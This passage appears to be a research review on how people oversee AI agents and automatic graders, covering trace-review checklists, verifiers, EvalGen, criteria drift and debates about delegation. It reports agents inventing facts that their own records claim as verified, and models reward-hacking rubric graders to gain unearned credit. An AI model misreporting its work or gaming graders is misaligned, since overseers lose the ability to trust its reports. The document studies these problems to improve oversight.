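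### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways to present a trace:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Clicking a box opened the relevant screenshots.
- The citation design gave a short written justification of the answer. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
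- The specification listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as having searched for trains on a Friday when the person asked for a Friday fare. An assumption is a choice the agent made along the way that affects the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

Requirements follow from the request, so they can be written before the agent starts. Assumptions are harder to predict. For example, few people would think to specify what to do about a missing youth price until the agent had failed to find it.

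The researchers made all the summaries by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to review three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. They could also open the full trace.

Participants detected 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart (9 of 23), 52% with the citations (12 of 23) and 65% with the specification (15 of 23). But each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the errors were to detect. The scoring varied too. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation tasks, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

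Participants were also slower with the specification, spending an average of nine minutes on each wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the citations. These times include thinking aloud. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant complained that the specification's "context is very torn apart". The specification's better detection rate may therefore come partly from the extra time people spent working out what the agent had done.

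### Accepting an answer because the steps look reasonable

Half the participants in the second study accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that the process "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. This is a common cause of overreliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output. A flowchart makes it easy to check that the agent compared two prices, but the agent may still have misread one of them. One participant thought the flowchart would reveal an error only if a whole step was based on a wrong assumption.

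People who judge agents' work for research make the same mistake. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) quotes an annotator who reviewed an agent's search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator was inclined to trust the agent because it had set the right filters and sorted the cars by price, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. The annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step".

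Supporting evidence can be equally persuasive. Four participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the evidence on the screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in earlier research, in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Shortening the explanation may not help with this. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

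Participants valued the specification partly because it could show what the agent had failed to find. One said the other two designs were "entirely unable to reflect that". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore based their final interface on the specification, which they connected to the trace so that people wouldn't lose the context.

### Testing the checklist

The final interface lists requirements and assumptions beside the full trace. Each requirement has a green tick if it has been met, a yellow question mark if this is unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicts it. Icons beside each item link to the relevant text or screenshot, which the interface highlights. From there, the reviewer can open the website.

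This should narrow the gulf of evaluation. A reviewer who wants to know where the youth price came from can click that requirement and go directly to the page, without reading a dozen navigation steps. The list also describes the result in terms of what she asked for, which shortens the semantic distance between the display and her question.

Twelve new participants each reviewed eight finished answers from Magentic-UI, which by then ran on GPT-5. They used the checklist for four answers and a close copy of the original trace display for the other four. The study balanced the order and tasks between participants. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

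They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the original display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the checklist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report averages for different kinds of judgement but not the counts, which can be calculated from the averages. With the checklist, nobody rejected a right answer, so 24 of the 37 correct judgements were acceptances of right answers and the other 13 must have been detections of wrong ones. With the original display, the averages fit only if they rejected two right answers, which leaves 22 correct acceptances and, again, 13 detections.

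| | Original display | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The whole improvement in accuracy therefore came from two fewer false alarms. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

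Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the checklist. In standard deviations, the difference was −0.65 (Hedges' g), with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12. The interval includes zero, so even this improvement is uncertain.

The largest effect was on participants' confidence when they missed an error (g = 0.85). Their confidence rose from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to nearly "quite confident" on the study's scale. The interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and it is based on only 11 ratings for each display, some of which must have come from the same people.

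The table also shows that, with the original display, participants who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong (5.05 compared with 3.64). With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both cases (4.71 and 4.82). If this holds more widely, a person who double-checks only the answers she feels unsure about would lose a useful warning.

The study doesn't rule out an effect of the checklist on accuracy. The interval for overall accuracy ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the checklist could moderately harm accuracy or greatly improve it. For wrong answers alone, a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent is consistent with a difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction.

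### Green ticks for false claims

The way the researchers filled in the checklist probably contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the items and ticks by hand, but they followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, to imitate a system that has access only to the trace. For example, they gave a green tick to any requirement that the trace falsely recorded as met.

Suppose the aquarium checklist includes "Uses the youth price for the five-year-old". If the agent writes that it couldn't find the price and made an estimate, the item gets a question mark and the reviewer knows where to look. If the agent writes that it found the price, the item gets a green tick, even if the price is invented. The checklist therefore helps when an agent admits a problem, but makes a false claim look as though somebody has checked it. The ticks reflect only what the agent wrote, whereas the gauge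 in Hutchins and colleagues' water tank example measured the water.

A green tick gives the reviewer little reason to click on the item and look at the screenshot, where she could discover that the price isn't there. One participant expected to check only some of the requirements because there were too many. Another said, "I don't know if I would trust the confidence", because the tick made the system seem completely certain. Participants often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

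Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that the ticks are the cause, but they didn't test a version without them. The *HANSEL* study suggests that ticks aren't the only possible cause. HANSEL reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place, and highlights the relevant parts, but it doesn't mark any requirement as met. In one task, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a reviewer could see and correct the wrong location on the page.

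Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and a display with source links for four others. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the links. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% with the links, and the difference was not significant. But people reached correct answers about 37 seconds faster with HANSEL and were more confident (6.05 out of 7, compared with 4.82). Some mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without looking closely at whether those actions were right. Well-organised evidence may be enough to make people more confident, even when it comes from the real website.

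Both interfaces also make it easier to check what the agent did than what it overlooked. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours long and available on a particular streaming service. It answered that no film qualified, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. To be sure that the agent is wrong, a reviewer has to find a film that it missed or wrongly ruled out. All 12 participants felt at least once that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

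Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give two reasons to interpret the result cautiously. The sample was small, which is why they reported effect sizes and intervals. Many participants also used the web to do the task themselves, which may have made the two conditions more alike. This is a plausible explanation for the equal detection rates, but it also means that everyday performance could be worse with either display, since several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort for ordinary, low-stakes tasks.

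Users also could not edit the checklist. Three participants wanted to change requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes, and three disagreed with assumptions they saw. An editable list would let a Seattle family change "not a Washington resident" and get a new total. This could help with wrong assumptions, because the family knows where it lives. It would help less with a requirement wrongly ticked as met, because the family would first have to notice the error. People's standards can also change as they look at the results, which makes it harder to write a complete list in advance.

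### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

A tick, like the payment panel in the flight-booking example, would be more trustworthy if it came from evidence outside the agent's own account. Rosset and colleagues built an automatic verifier that works this way. A language model writes the requirements from the task, without seeing what the agent did. In earlier versions, one request produced both the requirements and the scores, and the model tended to choose requirements that suited the agent's behaviour.

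The verifier then picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. It scores the agent's work once from the written record and once with the screenshots, and compares the two to find invented claims. If they conflict, the screenshots take precedence. A check like this could have found the missing item in the pizza order. The verifier separately looks for actions the person didn't request, such as adding a product to a cart when they only wanted to compare delivery times.

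In two sets of runs, the verifier passed only 1% and 8% of the runs that human judges had marked as failures. But it also rejected nearly a third of the runs they had marked as successes. Such a cautious verifier would give people fewer false ticks but more false alarms, and they might learn to ignore it if false alarms were frequent.

Rosset and colleagues also showed the verifier's reasoning to annotators who had already judged the runs themselves. The annotators changed 34 of their judgements about whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. This is more encouraging than the checklist result, because seeing the verifier's reasoning made people more critical. However, the study measured whether they came to agree with the verifier, not whether they were right. Some may have deferred to it, although the annotator who described the Porsche search reported rechecking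 the screenshots in another case and finding no support for the agent's claims.

A verifier can also check the application where the agent worked, not only the screenshots. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a system that inspects the application before writing its checks. The system marked failed runs as successful less often than two other automatic methods in all three test environments.

An independent check can still cover too little, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed a set of tests, and the results were accurate, but the tests covered only basic functions, as the instructions explained. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they handed in the defective code and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.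 A tick should therefore be labelled with what was checked, so that reviewers don't mistake "basic tests passed" for "all requirements met".

No outside check can settle the residency question in the aquarium task or decide whether a flight was "convenient". The list of assumptions is still needed for such choices, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies people wrote it by hand.

Current models find only some of the choices that belong on such a list. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. Each model saw only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. The best score, 0.518 out of 1, came with a method that groups related evidence for the model, which helped in most of the tests. An automatic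 assumptions list would therefore probably leave out some important choices, and people may take a short list to mean that the agent assumed very little. Two of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, however, suspected that something was missing when they saw few or no assumptions.

### Prompting people to look again

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before they accept an AI's output. For example, a reviewer might have to name the weakest piece of evidence before she can approve the aquarium total.

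The evidence for such prompts is mixed. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who had to identify an assumption also changed their rating of the AI's work more often than the control group, but this effect was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people in which three such prompts did not reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

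Showing people the case against an answer may work better than asking them to think of it themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. That share was 41.9% when people saw the model's reasoning and lowest when they saw both the merits and the faults of the answer. For the aquarium task, a checklist could put "The agent may have guessed this price" beside the total, as long as the doubt came from something other than the agent's own report.

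A visible failure can also make people more careful, but perhaps only until they see one correct result. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some of the agent's code visibly failed its tests. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

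## EvalGen: reusable criteria for judging many outputs

A reviewer can check one aquarium total by hand, but nobody can read every summary when a company runs the same prompt on thousands of contracts. Developers usually write automatic checks instead. Some are ordinary code, such as a word count, and others are model-run graders, which are prompts that ask a second language model a yes-or-no question about an output. A grader can make the same kinds of mistake as the model it grades, so somebody has to check the grader too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presented EvalGen, a tool that helps people write both kinds of check and compare the results with their own judgements. Unlike OOPrompt's saved properties, which store a request, EvalGen's criteria store a standard of judgement that people can edit and apply to any number of outputs.

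### From a prompt to a set of checks

Suppose someone has written a prompt that summarises supply contracts for her manager. GPT-4 generates suggested criteria from the prompt, such as "states the penalty for late delivery" and "stays under 300 words". She can edit or delete these, add her own, and choose whether code or a model should check each one. She can also mark at least five summaries before she sees any suggestions.

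GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check, since any one may be faulty, and EvalGen runs them all on every summary. While she waits, she marks individual summaries as good or bad. EvalGen alternates between showing her summaries that are probably bad, based on the checks, and ones that look fine. For each criterion, it keeps the version of the check that best matches her marks, and a report card shows her how closely they match.

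Shankar and colleagues measure agreement with two rates, which they combine into a score called alignment:

`coverage = bad outputs that fail a check / all bad outputs`

`false failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that fail a check / all good outputs`

`alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)`

"Good" and "bad" here mean whatever the person marked. When she uses several checks together, an output fails if it fails any of them.

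Suppose she marks 20 summaries, 12 as good and 8 as bad. For the penalty criterion, GPT-4 has written code that fails any summary without the word "penalty", and a grader that uses a model to check whether the summary gives the penalty and its amount.

| | Bad summaries failed | Good summaries failed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | 6 of 8 | 3 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
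| Grader | 5 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Grader and length check | 7 of 8 | 2 of 12 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The word search wrongly fails three good summaries that say "late fee" instead. Its alignment score is still slightly higher than the grader's, but users can limit false failures, and at the 20% limit used in the study described below, EvalGen would keep the grader. Adding the length check catches two more bad summaries and wrongly fails one more good one. An extra check can never lower the share of bad summaries caught or the share of good ones wrongly failed.

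The grader is also better than its coverage suggests. It passed three bad summaries, but two of those were bad only because they were too long, which the grader wasn't meant to check. EvalGen still counts them as misses because she gives each summary a single overall mark. Four participants in the study wanted to mark each criterion separately.

Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on two prompts, one that extracted facts from 84 doctor-patient conversations and one that wrote descriptions of 100 products. Two of the researchers marked every output as good or bad, and EvalGen received 16 of these marks for each prompt. EvalGen's four checks for the product descriptions caught 73% of the bad ones, while nine checks from SPADE, an earlier fully automatic system, caught 49%. Both sets also failed 39% of the good descriptions. For the medical conversations, both systems caught only a third of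 the bad outputs, even though a common fault was revealing a patient's personal information. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, which probably helped it. Newer models would make better graders, but these results show that a set of checks can look reasonable and still perform poorly.

### Criteria drift

Nine people who built products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The prompt they evaluated extracted up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, described each in a sentence, and was supposed to leave out hashtags. Eight participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But the participants disagreed about whether the finished checks matched their marks. On a scale from 1 to 7, four gave ratings of 5 or 6, one gave a 4, and four gave 3 or less.

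Many participants were unsure of their criteria while they marked outputs. They needed criteria to decide whether an output was good, but they worked out the criteria by looking at outputs. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift", and saw it in five of the nine participants. These five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing that it was bad.

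The rule about hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the # character and agreed with the second participant's marks but not the first's. A third participant, who was also unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

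EvalGen handled these changes badly. People could go back and change their marks, but to add a criterion they had to finish the process and start again. The two participants who had marked some outputs before choosing criteria found marking first very useful, and one of them discovered rules that the prompt didn't contain. Another participant, who had started with the suggestions, thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

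### What drift does to a fixed goal

EvalGen scores every check against a person's marks, which it treats as correct, so changing a mark changes every check's score. Suppose the contract reader marked two of her 20 summaries as bad only because they mentioned a penalty without its amount, and the grader failed both. After reading the rest, she decides that a mention is enough and changes both marks to good. The grader and the summaries are the same as before, but the grader now fails 3 of 6 bad summaries and 3 of 14 good ones. Its false failure rate has risen from 8% to 21%, which is over the limit.

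She may have realised that her manager only needs to know that a penalty exists, or she may have got used to the model's output and lowered her standard. The same doubt applies to the participants who relaxed "all" to "most". Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of error is easier to defend, and the hashtag rule only needed clearer wording. The term "criteria drift" covers all these cases, and the study couldn't separate participants working out what they wanted from participants lowering their standards to match the output. Asking the manager to judge the same summaries would help to distinguish the two.

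Criteria drift shows that part of a person's goal doesn't exist until they have seen some results, so even a better form couldn't collect the whole goal at the start. But much of it may exist beforehand, since most participants recognised their criteria in GPT-4's list before they had marked anything. They seem to have known roughly which qualities mattered, but not where to set the threshold for each.

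*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), a larger study, fits this reading. In it, 63 researchers rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that one idea appeared both times. Each person's two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the importance people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed much the same. The team also tuned a model to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. This seemed to bring an improvement, but it disappeared once they corrected for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. However, the average rating of that idea rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so people may have been rating inconsistently without changing their standards. Either way, one round of ratings is an unreliable target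 for a grader.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, because a new model or a revised prompt produces new kinds of output to react to. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the meaning of a rule. Their view is plausible, but their sessions were too short to test it. In practice, anyone who changes a criterion should look again at the outputs she has already marked. The web-agent reviewers who disagreed with the assumptions on a fixed checklist could not revise it.

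### Inspecting, versioning and disputing a criterion

People can only argue about a standard they know, and writing it down often reveals disagreements. In *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024) gave 12 AI safety experts at Apple a tool for writing rules about how a model should summarise messages. Users define concepts in plain language and combine them in if-then rules, such as blocking obscenities when the reader is a child. One expert defined "bullying" as abusive content intended to make a particular person feel bad, while another defined it as anything that affects the user's mental health. A built-in "bullying" filter would have hidden that difference. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built an editor for such arguments, in which small groups draft a model's rules together and each person can privately test how a model behaves under them. Twenty-two experts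 in mental health and law used it, and their rules were more novel than those written with a simpler tool. For example, they were more specific about when a model should refer someone to a human expert.

Inspecting criteria can also reveal how a model has been scoring. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system that has a model compare pairs of texts, collects its reasons, and turns them into criteria and scoring rules. One expert clicked on a criterion for student essays about the negative effects of computers and found that these essays scored 7, while essays about the positive effects scored 8. The expert suspected a bias, which would have been hard to notice by reading essays one at a time. But the criteria reflect only the reasons the model gave, which Chopra and colleagues warn may not be the real causes of its scores.

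Since standards change, people also need a record of earlier versions. Without one, a colleague can't tell whether this month's contract summaries pass more often because they are better or because someone relaxed the penalty criterion. In an experiment described in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), three legal experts wrote a policy in a structured file format and then copied the files into Word to edit them easily and track changes.

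### Whether the grader follows the criterion

A grader may not apply a written criterion as intended. Lam and colleagues checked this for ten of their experts' concepts. One researcher labelled 300 cases by hand, and the model's classifications agreed with 85.8% of the labels. The model found 99.2% of the cases that matched a concept, but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged were real matches. A second researcher labelled the same cases. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.79 between the two researchers, and 0.67 and 0.73 between the model and each of them, so the model agreed with the researchers nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

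The 99.2% is probably too high. For each concept, the model flagged about 12 of 400 cases, and the sample included most of those but only about one in 22 of the rest. Any matches the model missed were therefore unlikely to be in the sample.

Editing a criterion often doesn't change the judgement either, even when it should. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations while keeping the answer the same. A grader that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that probably doesn't explain most of the unchanged verdicts.

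Current graders can also misapply a criterion because of its wording. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion that a medical answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer made up entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the answer should fail, then recorded the criterion as met.

Clearer wording alone may not bring AI graders closer to human judgment. Han and Kim had five models grade the same texts, found the clauses on which they disagreed most, and asked another model to rewrite those clauses. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other sets of texts, neither kind of agreement reliably improved. The rewriting model could make a clause less ambiguous, but it had no information about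 which meaning the experts intended. In the hashtag case, for example, several graders could all have learned to look for the # character, which wouldn't have helped the participant who wanted Nike left out. Han and Kim suggest using the disagreements to find unclear clauses and asking people to settle what they mean.

Attune deals with the problem by turning rules into fixed constraints. If a clinician's rule gives unresponsive patients the highest severity score, every patient the model classifies as unresponsive gets that score. Chopra and colleagues compared this with putting the same scoring guidelines in a prompt, and counted how often the scores exactly matched expert labels.

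| Texts scored | Guidelines in a prompt | Rules in Attune |
|---|---|---|
| Patient notes | 78% | 86% |
| Student essays | 41% | 58% |
| Product search results | 56% | 62% |

The fixed rules were better each time, but 42% of the essays still got the wrong score. The researchers had also translated the guidelines into rules themselves, and a model still decides which patients count as unresponsive. Most of these texts were not AI outputs, but the task of applying written criteria to many texts is the same.

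Eight experts also used Attune for one scoring task each. They usually checked the criteria only once, near the start, but kept adjusting scores and rules. This differs from the constant revision that Shankar and colleagues saw. Attune's criteria came from the texts themselves, so they may have needed less revision. But the experts may also have stopped questioning a list that looked complete.

### Criteria as targets

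Model-run graders are attractive because they are cheap. RAND, a research organisation, found that its best grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a downloadable model that classifies text under any written policy the user supplies. A person can therefore apply one written paragraph, including any mistake in it, to millions of outputs. If the contract reader's grader wrongly fails 8% of good summaries, it fails one good summary in her sample but 800 in every 10,000.

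A criterion can also make a judgement look more settled than it is. One expert who used Lam and colleagues' tool liked the if-then rules because "it makes the thing so objective", but the rules depended on concepts that the experts had defined in their own ways. Chopra and colleagues also warn of this false sense of objectivity.

The risk grows when a model learns to satisfy the criteria. Developers now train models against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the training rewards answers that meet more of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. With a weak grader, the model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. Early in the medical training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39%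 of the newly credited criteria, and by the end it rejected 65%. The rejected criteria often asked for two things when the answer contained only one. With a stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rubrics were incomplete, so a better grader didn't solve the problem. When the panel used the rubric to compare medical answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The judges were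 all language models, so the comparison doesn't establish what doctors would have preferred.

Someone using EvalGen optimizes against her criteria far less than a training run does. But if she keeps revising her prompt until every summary passes, she may get a milder version of the same result, where every summary states the penalty but is otherwise no better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some of the criteria during training. She could do something similar by regularly reading a few passing summaries without looking at the criteria and asking whether she would send them to her manager. She might also notice faults that her criteria don't yet cover.

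## How overseeing AI outputs differs from exploring with them

Designers built most reified controls to help people make things, such as pictures, drafts and maps. Someone making a picture explores by trying something, looking at the result and deciding whether she wants it. Someone overseeing an agent is looking for a mistake that may not be there. A control that works well for one job may be little use for the other.

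### Five differences

Someone making a picture of a heron with AI-Instruments is exploring, while someone checking an agent's answer about annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium is overseeing. Participants in many steering experiments fall between the two because they have a target to copy.

| | Making a heron picture | Copying a target in DirectGPT | Checking the aquarium total |
|---|---|---|---|
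| Does she know the target? | Often not until she sees it | Yes, it stays on the screen | She knows the question but not the answer |
| Who decides what counts as success? | She does | The researchers, who set the target | The aquarium's price list, and the family for choices such as when to visit |
| Can she undo a mistake? | Usually, by making another picture | Yes, with the undo button | Only until she buys the passes |
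| How many outputs must she judge? | As many as she likes, until one pleases her | One at a time | Every answer she relies on |
| Where does the evidence come from? | The picture itself | The edited text or picture | Mostly the agent's own record |

She can tell whether she likes the heron just by looking at it, and she can't be wrong about that. But a total of $180 looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. To check the total, she needs evidence from outside the answer, and the most readily available source is the agent's account of its own work.

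Having more outputs also makes exploring easier and overseeing harder. If she likes one heron in five, a set of four gives her about a 59% chance of getting at least one she likes, and she can ignore the rest. If an agent gets 2% of its answers wrong, someone who relies on 50 of them has about a 64% chance of relying on at least one wrong answer. If that answer was a payment, the correct answers don't make up for the error.

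Many tasks combine exploration and oversight. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, seven participants changed their goals after seeing some results, and five of them did so by adding dishes after seeing the menu. Another participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Exploration can also hide factual errors. When Xu and colleagues had people plan a trip to a place they knew little about, participants relied mainly on the model and didn't look things up elsewhere, so they could have been happy with a plan that included a restaurant that didn't exist.

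### What a visible target measures

Participants could see what they had to produce in the DirectGPT study by Masson and colleagues, the Malleable Prompting study by Zhang and colleagues, and the mapping study in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*.

Zhang and colleagues point out that people given only a vague instruction, such as to write an email asking for a meeting, may stop after a basic first draft, which makes it hard to compare two tools. A target gives everyone the same goal and lets the researchers score the results. But the experiment then measures how well people translate a known goal into prompts and controls, not whether they would discover an error that nothing on the screen points to.

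Zhang and colleagues also adjusted their target texts until the differences between versions were easy to notice and either tool could reproduce them. This makes sense for a test of steering, but it removes much of what makes oversight difficult. The DirectGPT study came closer to testing oversight when participants had to judge whether the rest of a passage was intact, but the study did not count the unwanted changes they missed.

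Zhang and colleagues' participants also spent 15 minutes on their own writing, and the mapping study had a free exploration task, but neither study scored what people made. The AI-Instruments study had no set target and collected only opinions. Bo and colleagues' chatbot study is a partial exception because it compared the suggestions people got with preferences they had stated beforehand.

The data analysis experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues was much closer to oversight, because participants had to find the AI's mistakes without seeing the right answer. But they had help that a reviewer at work would usually lack. The researcher explained the relevant columns before each task, and every task contained two known problems, so participants were always right to be suspicious.

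### Shneiderman and Maes on control and delegation

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated in front of two conference audiences whether people should do the work themselves with visible controls or hand it to software that acts for them. Pattie Maes ran a research group on software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory.

Shneiderman wanted people to be able to understand the display and predict what the system would do, because he thought they would then take responsibility for the result. One of his examples was a chart showing how long each of 4,700 young offenders had waited for a decision about treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases than expected were over the limit. The chart also had some yellow lines that looked like a bug. Clicking on them revealed a group of drug cases from one county, all brought in on the same day. Nobody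 had known to look for this, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to find everything a person might notice at a glance.

Maes thought there was a limit to what people could handle this way. The web was too large and disorderly to fit on a chart, most of its users had no training, and they had more to keep track of every year. She thought they would eventually have to delegate, as busy people do with assistants. Kasbah, one of her group's agents, bought and sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and sell within two months, then leave it to negotiate. Maes accepted that delegating meant giving up control over the details. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want somebody else to do it.

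Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes described agents as a complement to direct manipulation and wanted people to be able to bypass the agents. Shneiderman accepted automation behind a predictable interface, as in a car whose engine adjusts itself while the pedal keeps working the same way. Maes also observed that they studied different problems, since he worked mostly with professionals and well-organised data, while she worked with untrained people and the web.

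Maes and Shneiderman's answers to a question about cockpits and medical systems are the most relevant to oversight. Maes said she had chosen applications where errors do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation when they are unsure what it will do. Agents now book flights and delete files, so the case for delegation can no longer rely on errors being minor, as Maes's did. Some of Shneiderman's position is also dated, since he considered natural-language interfaces a failure.

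### Horvitz's middle position

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed combining the two approaches in a mixed-initiative interface, where either the person or the software can take the next step. He demonstrated the idea with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped people schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted to open her calendar. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in a draft appointment that she could edit.

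Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If `p` is the probability that she wants the action, then:

`expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)`

He calculated the value of asking and of doing nothing in the same way, and LookOut took whichever option scored highest.

Suppose that opening the calendar saves her 20 seconds when she wants it and wastes 5 seconds when she doesn't, while asking first saves 15 seconds or wastes 2. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that she wants it is below about 12%, ask if it is between 12% and 38%, and open the calendar if it is higher. The threshold for acting without asking is much higher for an agent that is about to pay for a flight with someone's personal card. If a correct guess saves a minute, a wrong one creates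 an hour of paperwork, and asking saves 50 seconds or wastes 10, the agent should buy the flight without asking only if it is more than 99.7% sure.

Horvitz also recommended that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and let the person choose. This avoids false precision. The aquarium agent could similarly have given a range of totals when it couldn't find the youth price.

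The calculation assumes that people answer the question properly. If they say yes to everything, asking only delays the action. LookOut's questions concerned meetings that people had just read about, so they presumably knew the answer. An agent's question about whether to run a command may be much harder to answer.

### What people stop seeing when they delegate

According to Masson and colleagues, direct manipulation is possible only if the objects of interest stay in view and within reach, and this may be its biggest difference from chat. Delegation takes away that continuous view, because people hand over a task so that they can do something else instead of watching it.

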